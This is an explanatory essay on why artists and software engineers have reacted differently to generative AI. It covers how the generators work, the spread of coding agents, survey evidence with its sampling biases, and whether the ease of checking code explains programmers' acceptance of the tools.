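# Why artists and software engineers have reacted so differently to generative AI

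## The tools, the two professions and how the disagreement began

Generative AI models produce images, music, text or computer code on request, after training on large collections of existing work. Versions good enough for ordinary use reached the public from 2021 onwards. Many illustrators, photographers and musicians objected early and still object. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* and found most of them strongly opposed to using it. Most software engineers, by contrast, adopted it for their daily work. Yet both groups earn a living by making things that a machine can now also make, and both supplied training material, mostly without knowing it.

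### How the generators work

Developers train a generative model on a very large number of pictures, recordings or program files. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers that developers adjust until the network predicts those examples well. The user steers the finished model with a prompt, an instruction usually written in ordinary language. Models for images, music and code differ mainly in what the network predicts.

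Most image generators rely on diffusion. During training, the software adds random visual noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made the method work with much less computation by compressing each picture first and running diffusion on the compressed version. Training then minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖², where ε is the noise, z_t is the compressed picture after t steps of added noise, y is the accompanying text, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, with the prompt as y. It then expands the result to full size.

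Even the deliberately small image model in *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) was trained on 800 million pictures. A language model wrote captions of about 109 words each, and automatic filters removed pictures that were blurred or watermarked, or that scored low on a measure of aesthetic quality. The finished model produces a picture in about three seconds on a single data-centre chip. Users don't need to write a good prompt, because a separate language model expands a short or vague request into a detailed one before the image model receives it. *Lens* describes this rewriting as standard practice in current systems.

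Sound takes more preparation, since a recording holds tens of thousands of numbers for every second. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains how this works in MusicGen, an open model from 2023. A compression program turns the sound into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens, which are entries from a fixed table. The model learns to continue sequences of these tokens, and produces 200 of them for a second of music, or 6,000 for a thirty-second clip. Other music generators use diffusion, and several recent ones combine the two methods, with one network that outlines the whole song and another that fills in the audio. One 2026 system, Qwen-Music, trained on more than five million hours of recordings. It is usually unknown whose recordings these systems trained on. Of the 105 entries in the tutorial's comparison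 tables, 43 list only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data.

Code generators are language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text from everything before it. They can learn to write programs because programs are also text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an existing language model trained further on Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The researchers tested it on 164 small programming problems they had written, each with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check its answers. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. Given a hundred attempts at each, it found at least one working answer for 70.2 per cent.

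### From completing lines to coding agents

GitHub (2021) announced GitHub Copilot, which ran on a version of Codex, as an "AI pair programmer" on 29 June 2021. Copilot suggested "whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer typed. The programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion, so a person still assembled the program piece by piece.

A coding agent does far more with the same kind of model, because it puts the model in a loop and gives it tools. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, set out the cycle:

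1. The agent's software sends the model a description of the task.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests.
3. The software carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and adds the result to a running record.
4. The whole record goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete.

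An agent asked to add a feature might search the project for the relevant code, edit it until it compiles, run the tests, and use the error messages to correct its next attempt. The user can approve every step or leave the agent to work in the background. Some users accept the generated code without reading it closely, which programmers call vibe coding.

The software around the model can be small. For *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), Valente built a working agent, Ark, in 1,471 lines of code, of which the central loop takes 18. Ark has five tools: it can list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. Using a small commercial model, it solved eight of ten maintenance tasks. OpenAI's current Codex, an agent that shares its name with the 2021 model, wrote almost all of Ark. Valente reviewed all of that code, and 37 per cent of the recorded changes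 reorganised existing code. This is a fair picture of how the work shifts, with less typing and more specifying, reading and tidying.

Copilot has changed in the same way. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists it as a coding agent that works within the process where programmers propose changes to a project and colleagues approve them.

### How artists and software engineers earn their living

Many illustrators are freelancers who work on commission. A publisher, game studio or private client agrees a fee for a book cover or character design, and when the piece is finished the illustrator needs another commission. Photographers often work the same way, and may also license existing pictures for a fee. Musicians earn money from performances, session fees, commissions for film and advertising, and royalties, which are small payments owed when someone buys, broadcasts or streams a recording.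 In all these arrangements, a buyer can stop buying without dismissing anyone. The artist gets no notice period or severance, and often never learns which jobs went elsewhere.

Musicians have a further difficulty because a record company often controls the recording. The company can license a catalogue to an AI company while the musicians who played on it argue over their share. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a June 2026 suit in which the American Federation of Musicians makes that complaint against several labels.

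Some artists are salaried rather than freelance, including concept artists and animators at film and game studios. The artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed reported pressure over AI from bosses and peers as well as clients.

Most software engineers are salaried, and few sell programs by the piece. They maintain existing systems by fixing faults, adding features without breaking old ones, and reading each other's changes. The same team will probably have to understand an engineer's code a year after it was written. An engineer who finishes a task in half the time earns the same salary and moves on to the next one.

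A salary gives software engineers some protection from a sudden loss of orders, but it doesn't entitle them to a share of what the tool saves, and their employer can still decide that a smaller team is enough. The programmer's essay *Programmers and artists share the same fight against generative AI* (2026) criticizes layoffs, employers who now expect more output at the same hourly rate, and a job that has become managerial for people who liked writing code.

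### From Copilot to the agents, 2021 to 2026

Artists had worked with computers for decades before the image generators of 2022. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) traces the practice from Harold Cohen's drawing program Aaron and Vera Molnár's geometric images to a machine-generated picture that Christie's sold in 2018. These were artists' own experiments, whereas the 2022 generators let people with no training in drawing ask for a finished picture.

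OpenAI announced the first of its DALL·E image models at the start of 2021, but few people could use one until the following year. In March 2022 the company gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2. A rival, Midjourney, opened to the public in July. By September anyone could sign up for DALL·E, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users making over two million images a day.

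Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that it stood out because its maker, Stability AI, had released the whole model. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home, and the licence allowed commercial use. The company's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022), described a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Stability AI meant this as a boast, but an illustrator could just as easily read it as an admission of wrongdoing.

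Companies had marketed the image generators to artists, but opinion turned against the tools after it became public that the training collections contained copyrighted work. The most visible protest came in December 2022 on ArtStation, a portfolio site that PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) called one of the most important for professional artists in film and games. Users of image generators had been adding "trending on Artstation" to their prompts because, as The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) explained, the phrase made the output look more like the site's most popular pictures. By the time of the protest, generated images were also appearing on the site's front page.

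Members responded by uploading a "no AI" sign to their portfolios thousands of times within a week, until it dominated the trending page. According to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, moderators took the signs down and members put them back up. By 16 December ArtStation had introduced a "NoAI" tag for artists who wanted to keep their work out of AI systems. The tag did little to calm anyone, since artists had to tag their works one at a time and anything untagged stayed available. ArtStation said it did not want to become "a gatekeeper" that stifled AI research.

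Music generators came later. Modrzejewski and colleagues date the change to early 2023, when the model MusicLM produced minutes of convincing music from a text description. In 2024 the companies Suno and Udio offered whole songs with vocals, and record labels sued. Some of the labels changed course in late 2025. Universal announced a settlement and licences in October, and Warner reached agreements with Udio and Suno in November. Suno released its sixth version on 9 September 2026 with Warner among its named partners, and nine days later Universal and Sony companies filed a new suit. Image generators also kept improving during these years. In March 2025 people used a new one from OpenAI to fill social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli.

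Programmers held no protest as large as the one on ArtStation, even when the tools began to take over whole tasks. Robbes and colleagues date the arrival of coding agents as everyday products to the first half of 2025. They searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as configuration files and co-author lines, and estimated that between 22 and 29 per cent of the projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026. Large, mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. The method can miss agent use, because users can switch the traces off, and it can overstate it, because a single trace is little guide to how much of the work an agent did. Even with these limitations, the estimate suggests very fast adoption for tools about a year old.

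### Weinersmith's puzzle

In December 2024 the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith wondered publicly why most of the programmers he knew were excited about AI replacing much of what they do, while most of the artists he knew were not. He found this especially odd because code looked like the easier problem for a machine. There are huge data sets of it, and it is easy to check. Models improve quickly where a computer can check the answers, so one might have expected the programmers to be more worried.

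Not everyone shared the premise. Two years earlier, in *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) had forecast that AI would replace artists long before programmers. They thought difficult creative tasks were proving far easier to automate than fairly simple programming ones. If they were right, there is no puzzle, because each profession judged its own prospects correctly. That was easier to believe when coding tools completed lines. Now that an agent can take a description of a fault and return a tested repair, the programmers' cheerfulness is puzzling again.

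Weinersmith was reporting on acquaintances, and his wording leaves room for a distinction between automating someone's work and eliminating their job. A person can be delighted to see a machine take over much of their daily work and still dread losing the job. Whether people feel differently about the two may depend on their profession.

Six explanations are worth testing, and several could be true together:

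- Programmers can run generated code and catch many of its faults cheaply, while no comparable test settles whether a picture or a song is right.
- A fault in software can be expensive enough that employers keep skilled people to find and repair it, whereas a client can often live with a flawed illustration.
- Almost anyone can get a usable picture from a short prompt, but getting a dependable program may still take an engineer's expertise.
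- Buyers may use image and music generators in place of a paid artist, while coding tools make the engineer who uses them more valuable and cheaper software leads people to want more of it.
- Artists may object above all to companies training on their work, and imitating their styles, without consent or payment, whereas many programmers already published code for others to reuse.
- Making the work by hand may be much of the point for an artist and for the audience, while many programmers regard code as a means to a working product.

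## How far attitudes differ, and how well surveys measure it

Surveys cover many people beyond Weinersmith's acquaintances, but reports of them often don't distinguish between whether people like the tools, use them, trust their output, and think them good for their profession. Each of these can change without the others. For instance, an illustrator may use an image generator every week only because a client insists.

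Programmers' use of AI tools can rise while their opinion of them worsens. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an annual survey, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares the 2024 and 2025 editions. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 62 to 79 per cent, while the share with a favourable view of them fell from 72 to 60 per cent and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6 to 20 per cent. Among people still learning to program, favourable views fell further, from 72 to 53 per cent, yet the share worried about AI replacing jobs stayed at 15 per cent.

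### Programmers mostly like the tools, and a third are unhappy at work

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who answered the question about attitude, 62 per cent were favourable towards using AI tools in their work, and half of those were very favourable. Another 15 per cent were neutral and about 22 per cent unfavourable, though only 7 per cent were very unfavourable. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) put the favourable share at 71 per cent among people who use AI daily. Using the tools may make people more favourable, or people who like them may use them more.

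But in the same survey, 33 per cent of the 18,876 people who answered a question about their jobs were not happy at work, and only 22 per cent were happy. The remaining 45 per cent were labelled "complacent", which could mean contented or resigned. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) presented the survey to TechRadar's readers as a story about burnout and distrust over jobs, while Stack Overflow headed its own section on AI use with the finding that 62 per cent like it. The published totals can't show whether the unhappy third are also the people who dislike AI, or whether AI made them unhappy.

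How much programmers use AI is hard to measure. Of the respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73 per cent use them every day. Stack Overflow's results page also reports that 80 per cent of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but the company's announcement appears to apply that figure only to daily users, which would make the share of all programmers smaller. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow changed both its question about use and its way of identifying professional developers in 2026, so part of any difference from 2025 may come from the questionnaire.

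These respondents are not a random sample. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and respondents choose to take part. In its invitation, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026), Stack Overflow asked readers whether they were "AI-pilled, curious or wary, or sharpening pitchforks as a neo-Luddite", which is an effective way to attract people with strong opinions in either direction. It also admitted that the survey was long. The survey had 103 questions, and fewer than half of the respondents answered the one on attitude.

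It isn't obvious whether all this makes the result too high or too low. In the 2026 survey 64 per cent reported visiting Stack Overflow less for simple questions, and programmers who now take every question to an AI assistant may never have seen the invitation. If so, 62 per cent is too low. JetBrains, which sells programming software, tried to correct for this kind of problem in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025). It weighted the answers of 24,534 developers by country, employment, programming language and use of its own products, and still warned that some bias might remain. Weighting can correct an imbalance in something the researchers measured, such as nationality, but not one in enthusiasm for AI, because nobody knows the true figure to weight towards.

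### Visual artists who almost all object

Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine per cent disliked generative AI, and 92 per cent disliked it strongly. Eighty-five per cent never used it in their work, and 88 per cent never used an image generator. But 45 per cent came across generated images in their practice every day, and only 6 per cent never did. Several artists had received a client's generated picture as the starting point for a commission.

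Those who had used the tools had often done so because an employer or client wanted them to. About a third of respondents said clients or superiors had encouraged them to use AI, a third said they had been discouraged, and a third reported neither. The encouragement came mostly from formal employers and the discouragement mostly from freelancers' clients, so whether an artist uses AI depends partly on who is paying. Respondents also varied more in their expectations than in their feelings. Sixty-one per cent expected AI to harm their careers and 17 per cent expected it to benefit them, and some of these thought customers would value handmade work more.

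The researchers tried to verify that respondents were real professionals. They recruited 35 people through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The first author recruited the other 343 from online communities by asking artists in their own social network to share a screening form on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. Applicants had to supply evidence such as a portfolio before receiving a personal link. Of the respondents who said whether they earned their living mainly from art, three quarters did.

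A portfolio proves that a respondent is an artist, but the sample may still not be typical of artists. The first author is a professional illustrator, and invitations passed between friends tend to reach people who think alike. Jiang and colleagues warn that advertising the survey as a study of workplace effects may have attracted people with strong and negative views, and they do not claim to represent all professional artists. Most respondents lived in North America or Europe. Two thirds identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. The researchers suggest that art may be more accessible to people who face discrimination in ordinary employment, but the high shares may equally reflect which online communities the invitation reached.

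A simple calculation shows roughly how much such bias could matter. Suppose a share p of all professional artists dislike generative AI, and an artist who dislikes it is k times as likely to end up in the sample as one who doesn't. The odds of dislike in the sample are then k × p/(1 − p). Jiang and colleagues found odds of 99 to 1. If only half of all artists disliked the technology, k would have to be 99. If only 22 per cent did, the same share as among Stack Overflow's programmers, k would have to be about 350. Recruitment through friends can skew a sample strongly, especially if whole circles of AI-using artists never hear of the survey, but a factor of 350 is hard to believe.

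The figure on use is much more sensitive to who chose to respond. If half of all artists never used generative AI, a response rate about six times as high among non-users as among users would be enough to produce the survey's 85 per cent. A difference that large seems quite possible among unpaid volunteers who heard about the survey from people they know.

### Creative workers who use AI every day

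Other surveys seem to give very different results. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reported on an Envato survey of 1,033 creative workers in 103 countries and territories. Eighty-seven per cent used AI at work at least occasionally, and 58 per cent used it daily, up from 49 per cent a year earlier. The earlier survey had a larger sample, of more than 1,700 people according to Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art*, so the rise may partly reflect who answered. The share who actively avoided AI also rose, from 3 to 8 per cent.

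Envato, which Shutterstock owns, sells creative assets and AI tools, and May's article was sponsored content. Hichame Assi, Shutterstock's president, told May that the idea for the survey came from watching working creatives who use Envato. People who refuse to use AI have less reason to buy from a company that sells it. If the respondents were mostly Envato customers, 58 per cent is a fair estimate of those customers' habits but a poor one for illustrators in general.

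Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, has a similar interest and has published several surveys. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports a survey of 1,433 people in the United States and Britain, conducted over four days in April 2026. Respondents weren't told which company was asking, which makes them less likely to have flattered it. But only 606 of them were creative professionals, people whose main paid work is in design, video, photography, illustration or a related field. The other 827 were what Adobe calls creators, a group that includes hobbyists. In a larger survey with the Harris Poll, Adobe (2026) questioned more than 16,000 creators in eight countries. Anyone who regularly published digital content qualified, whatever they did for a living.

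Adobe describes 85.6 per cent of the professionals in the April survey as "net-positive" about AI, yet 46 per cent of the Americans and 51 per cent of the British thought it likely to threaten their profession. Adobe's researchers rightly see no contradiction, since a tool can speed up work and still reduce what clients will pay for it.

Their figures for particular tasks also show that saying someone "uses" AI tells us little. Of the American photographers, 58 per cent made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting objects from backgrounds, but only 8 per cent used it when setting up cameras and lights. In Adobe's related study of nearly 2,000 people, *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), the largest group, at 41 per cent, was undecided. Most of this group used AI at least weekly, but only a quarter used it daily.

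Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026) claims by far the largest sample, more than 150,000 working creatives. Contra runs a marketplace for freelancers and combined the survey answers with data from that marketplace. A sample that large removes nearly all random error but does not reduce selection bias. If most respondents were Contra members, a sample of 150,000 would represent illustrators outside the marketplace no better than a sample of 1,500.

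The most useful of these surveys, Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), came from a design magazine rather than a seller of AI tools. It covered 882 creative professionals, 43 per cent of whom had more than ten years' experience. Eighty-six per cent used AI tools in their work, almost exactly Envato's figure. Only 10 per cent thought AI's overall effect on their industry was positive, while 58 per cent called it mixed and 28 per cent negative. When asked which design trend they were most sick of, respondents named AI more than 70 times, while gradients came second with 19 mentions. The magazine concluded that creatives use AI because they feel they have to. That is plausible, though some of the 58 per cent who saw a mixed effect may use it willingly.

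Much of the difference between these results and the Carnegie Mellon survey must come from the mix of occupations among those who took part. "Creatives" include marketing designers, video editors and studio founders as well as illustrators. Creative Bloq's *3D artists are shunning AI generators, survey suggests* compares Envato's high figures with much lower use in another branch of the same industry. Envato and Creative Boom may also have counted people who use a chatbot for their emails, but this explains the difference less well, because Jiang and colleagues asked about text as well as pictures and just 15 per cent of their artists used generative AI of any kind.

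Some of the difference probably comes from artists concealing their AI use. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that "Art Directors will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch using AI. An artist who has heard that has a reason to answer "never" on a survey, particularly one reached through a personal link from a fellow illustrator. More than half of the AI users in Envato's survey had used AI on important client work without telling the client. Programmers face the opposite pressure because employers increasingly expect them to use the tools.

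### Musicians fall in between

The best recent evidence on professional musicians comes from the recording magazine Sound On Sound. *AI & Music Tech In 2026* (Inglis, 2026) reported answers from almost 1,200 music makers, more than 70 per cent of them working professionals with over ten years in production and engineering. Only a fifth felt positive or very positive about AI in music technology, while roughly 40 per cent were neutral and 40 per cent negative.

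Again, a fifth of respondents used AI regularly. About half used it occasionally or as an experiment, and fewer than a fifth had no interest in it. More than a third feared that relying on AI would compromise their creative intentions or make their work less individual, and nearly as many had ethical doubts. More than a quarter had found the tools too poor for professional work. Even so, almost three fifths thought AI could take over tedious jobs such as tuning vocals and editing drums. In the future, 58 per cent expected AI to play a mainly supporting role, and only 9 per cent expected full automation.

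Sonarworks, which sells studio software and recently launched an AI singer, paid for the survey. It presumably wanted to find more enthusiasm, which makes the result somewhat more credible. Inglis calls the sample representative because most respondents are experienced professionals, but this is too confident. Their experience makes their answers useful, but it doesn't show that other professionals would answer the same way. Producers and engineers also work with software every day, so session players and songwriters may well be less comfortable with AI than they are.

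Songwriters and composers were gloomier about what AI will do to their profession. PRS for Music, which collects their royalties in Britain, received survey responses from more than 2,630 members. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Harteam Moore, 2026) reported that 79 per cent worried about competition from generated music, five percentage points more than in 2023. Seventy-six per cent agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods, up seven points. Concern grew even though the share who felt they had a better understanding of how AI makes music rose by 19 points over the same period, to more than 70 per cent. PRS campaigns for tighter rules on AI, and members who share its concern were probably more likely to respond.

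ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) collects several estimates of AI use, which vary with the organisation that ran the survey. The music software company LANDR found that 87 per cent of 1,241 people in its community had used AI somewhere in their production process. Royalty societies found much lower rates among their respondents, with 38 per cent of 4,274 in Australia and New Zealand in 2024, 47 per cent of 1,108 in Finland and 34 per cent of 1,257 in Spain. The societies' figures are probably closer to the truth for composers as a whole, because people join a royalty society to get paid, whether or not they like new software.

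When musicians say they use AI, they usually don't mean that they generate whole songs with it. Moises' *Tools, not tricks* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,525 musicians by the research firm Water & Music, which recruited about 80 per cent of them among users of Moises, an AI music app. Two thirds had used AI for music in the past year, including 78 per cent of the professionals and 60 per cent of the hobbyists. Of those who had, 71 per cent used it to separate a finished recording into its parts, such as voice and drums. Only 24 per cent generated whole songs, or about 16 per cent of everyone in the survey. Separating a recording is closer to audio repair than to composition, and a musician can do it every day and still loathe song generators such as Suno.

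### One sample, several headlines

The wording of a question can affect a survey's results as much as the choice of respondents. In March 2026 Muse Group, which owns the notation program MuseScore and the audio editor Audacity, surveyed about 1,200 users of its products. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* reported that 78 per cent were open to AI tools and 82 per cent were "against music generation". The full results, *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026), show that the 82 per cent came from a question asking respondents to choose the one place in their work where AI was most acceptable. Eighteen per cent chose generation that they could guide and edit, and Muse Group counted everyone else as opposed, including the 3 per cent who were not sure. When asked directly about generative AI, 67 per cent of the same respondents were open to it and 17 per cent were opposed.

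Answers changed again when the questions were more specific. Half of respondents accepted AI generating drum patterns, 37 per cent accepted generated lyrics, and 32 per cent accepted AI finishing a song by itself. A journalist could therefore report that musicians welcome generative AI or that they reject it, depending on which figure they chose. Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (2026) describes the same split among 1,792 creative professionals. Nearly 60 per cent were willing to work with AI tools, but only 6.7 per cent found fully generated content acceptable.

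Muse Group's survey is also a poor guide to people who earn their living from music. Its percentages for professionals are consistent with a group of just 98 people. Seventy-one per cent of them were open to AI features and 19 per cent were opposed, but those figures would change noticeably if a dozen people had answered differently. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most hostile group in the survey, with 28 per cent opposed to AI features. They were also the age group most likely to have used none in the past three months. Part of the reason may be how they understood the term, since 48 per cent of them took "AI features" to mean generating new content, against 33 per cent of those aged 45 to 54.

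Some survey questions push people towards an answer. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports on a survey of British creative professionals by DIGIT Lab, a research centre at the University of Exeter. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that generated work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences" than human work. That question combines two claims, and its wording suggests the expected reply. Someone who thinks generated pictures all look alike but are very popular cannot answer it accurately.

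Companies can also overstate a result when they summarise it. Adobe lists among its key findings that 84.8 per cent of American creative professionals "feel positively about AI", but explains further on that this figure measures feelings about AI's effect on brainstorming, the task with the highest score in the survey. Stack Overflow reported that programmers' trust in AI output rose from 31 to 87 per cent within a year, but the 87 per cent includes the 48 per cent who trust it only when they can easily verify it.

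### How much of the gap is real

The main results, set side by side, show that any two surveys rarely measured the same thing. A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

| Survey | Who answered | Liking | Use | Effect on the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Programmers, mostly through the company's own channels | 62% favourable, 22% unfavourable | 73% of coding-tool users use them daily | – |
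| Jiang and colleagues | 378 verified visual artists | 99% dislike | 15% at work | 61% expect harm to their careers |
| Creative Boom | 882 creative professionals | – | 86% at work | 10% positive, 28% negative |
| May, on Envato's survey | 1,033 creative workers | – | 87% at work, 58% daily | – |
| Adobe | 403 American creative professionals | 86% "net-positive" | Varies by task | 46% see a threat |
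| Inglis | Almost 1,200 music makers, mostly professional | 20% positive, about 40% negative | 20% regularly | – |
| Harteam Moore, on PRS for Music | More than 2,630 songwriters and composers | – | – | 76% see a risk to livelihoods |

Illustrators and similar artists really do express more negative attitudes than programmers. Even if the Carnegie Mellon sample badly exaggerates the gap, no plausible selection bias could produce 92 per cent strong dislike if artists held the same views as Stack Overflow's programmers. The groups differ even more in the strength of their feelings than in the direction, since only 7 per cent of the programmers were very unfavourable. The gap between music producers and programmers is smaller but still wide. A fifth of the producers are positive, compared with three fifths of the programmers. Many producers are neutral, and about 40 per cent are opposed, roughly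 twice the share of programmers.

Some of the difference comes from what people had in mind when they answered. Stack Overflow asked programmers about AI tools in their own work, and most of them probably thought of a coding assistant. Jiang and colleagues asked artists about generative AI, and an illustrator is likely to think of Midjourney and the companies behind it. The Muse Group survey gives a rough idea of how much this can matter, since 76 per cent of its respondents were open to AI that helps with technical tasks, nine points more than were open to generative AI. A shift of that size would narrow the gap between programmers and illustrators but leave most of it.

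The evidence doesn't support a simple contrast between programmers and the wider group that marketers call creatives. Adobe's professionals appear more favourable than Stack Overflow's programmers, and although Adobe sells AI tools, it hid its name from respondents. Creative Boom's respondents were much more negative, but they were judging AI's effect on an industry. Programmers might be pessimistic about that too, given their answers on job satisfaction. A designer who adapts photographs for advertisements may have more in common with a programmer than with a book illustrator.

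The gap in use is smaller and less certain. Designers and other commercial creatives seem to use AI about as widely as programmers do, though many programmers probably use it for more hours and for more central parts of their job. Musicians use it less, if the royalty societies' samples are a fair guide, and seldom to generate complete songs. Illustrators probably use it least, but the true share could easily be two or three times the 15 per cent that Jiang and colleagues found. A better survey would ask artists and programmers in the same workplaces the same questions, as the games industry's annual survey roughly does.

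## Checking the output: code and pictures compared

Weinersmith expected code to be the easier problem for a machine partly because code is easy to check. An output's verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can establish that it is right, depends on who can check it, how much effort it takes them and what standard they apply.

Sometimes only one person can check an AI's output. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself on the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. He found some big errors and many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed.

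The effort of checking work matters mainly in comparison with the effort of doing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives several examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics exam or a good set of tests does for a program.

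A sudoku also has rules that every solver accepts, so two people who check the same grid will agree on whether it is correct, but they may disagree about whether a love song is good.

### A function, a book cover and a song

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function, a small named piece of a program, that splits a restaurant bill. It should take the total in pence and the number of diners, and return what each diner owes. The model might reply with this code, in the programming language Python:

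```python
def split_bill(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share = total // people
    extra = total % people
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (people - extra)
```

For a bill of 100 pence and three diners, the function returns 34, 33 and 33. The easiest check to run is the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run. It rejects a missing bracket within milliseconds, but it would accept a function that charged every diner the full bill. A type checker catches a little more. The word "int" in the first line specifies whole numbers, so the type checker reports an error if another part of the program supplies a name, or 10.50. It can't detect the mistake if somebody enters 10, meaning pounds, where the function expects 1,000 pence, because both are whole numbers.

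Tests run the function and check its answers. The programmer could write down a few bills with known answers, or state rules that every correct answer must follow: the shares must add up to the bill, and no two may differ by more than a penny. A computer can check thousands of random bills against those rules in about a second, and this function will pass for any realistic party size. For a party of minus three, it returns an empty list, which leaves the bill unpaid, but the programmer will find this only by thinking to test such an odd case.

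Finally, a colleague can read the code. They may know that the program already has a function for dividing money, or may ask why the first person on the list always pays the extra penny. Tests won't reveal either issue unless somebody has already thought of it. The programmer Alperen Keles objects more generally to the idea that machines check code by themselves, because a person chooses which facts the machine will check, and two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system.

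Suppose a publisher asks an image generator for the cover of a crime novel. Software can confirm that the file is large enough to print and that the title is spelt correctly, but somebody has to look at the cover to judge the rest. The art director may want it to resemble other crime novels without being mistaken for one of them, while the author may want the house to match the description in chapter three. Each can decide in seconds, and they may well disagree. Sales figures arrive months later, and because the book came out with only one cover, nobody will find out how the rejected ones would have sold.

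A song takes longer to check than a picture because someone has to listen to it. An art director could look through a hundred covers in a few minutes and throw out most of them, whereas a hundred three-minute songs last five hours. Software can measure a song's length, tempo and loudness, but not how good the chorus is. Listeners may need to hear it several times before they can decide, and even then they will disagree.

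Pictures are quick to check, often quicker than code. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. But pictures have no standard that everyone accepts and a machine can apply.

### Does easy checking make people accept AI?

The argument that checking explains the programmers' attitude has two premises:

1. A machine can check code.
2. People accept an unreliable tool when they can cheaply check what it produces.

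We would therefore expect programmers to accept AI tools. People who make this argument usually use it to explain the artists' reaction too, saying that artists have no such check.

The second premise makes economic sense. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the consultant John D. Cook (2024) argues that an unreliable model is fine where checking a result is far easier than producing one. Clients had been hiring Cook to measure how well language models performed. None expected perfection, but they wanted to know whether the error rate was acceptable.

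The time it takes to check a model's output can determine whether using the model saves time. Let c be the time a check takes and p the probability that an attempt is right. If generating an attempt takes almost no time, the check is reliable and the user keeps trying until an attempt passes, the expected time is c/p. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and the model is right a third of the time. With a five-minute check, the user finishes in fifteen minutes on average, but with a half-hour check it takes an hour and a half, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

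But quick checking is not enough to win people over. An illustrator can see in a second that a hand is wrong or that the light comes from two directions, so c is tiny, and by the same arithmetic artists should be among the keenest users of image generators. Yet 85 per cent of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey never used generative AI in their work.

The argument is stronger when applied to what happens after an attempt fails. A failed test shows which input gave which wrong answer, and a coding agent can use that to correct its next attempt, so most bad attempts are rejected while the programmer does something else. If an art director thinks the eyes in a portrait look lifeless, that comment gives an image generator much less information about what to change, and a person has to look at every new version. This makes the tools less pleasant for artists to use than for programmers,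 but the difference seems too small to explain 92 per cent strong dislike.

### Trust among programmers, and a changed question

In 2026 Stack Overflow asked programmers how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work. The 14,304 people who answered had to choose one of six replies:

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
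| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The table is good evidence that programmers want to check AI output, since nearly half made their trust depend on easy checking. It is weaker evidence that checking is why they like the tools, so it supports the second premise less than it first appears to. People hardly need to trust something they have just checked, and a programmer who thinks AI output is usually wrong could honestly choose the most popular reply.

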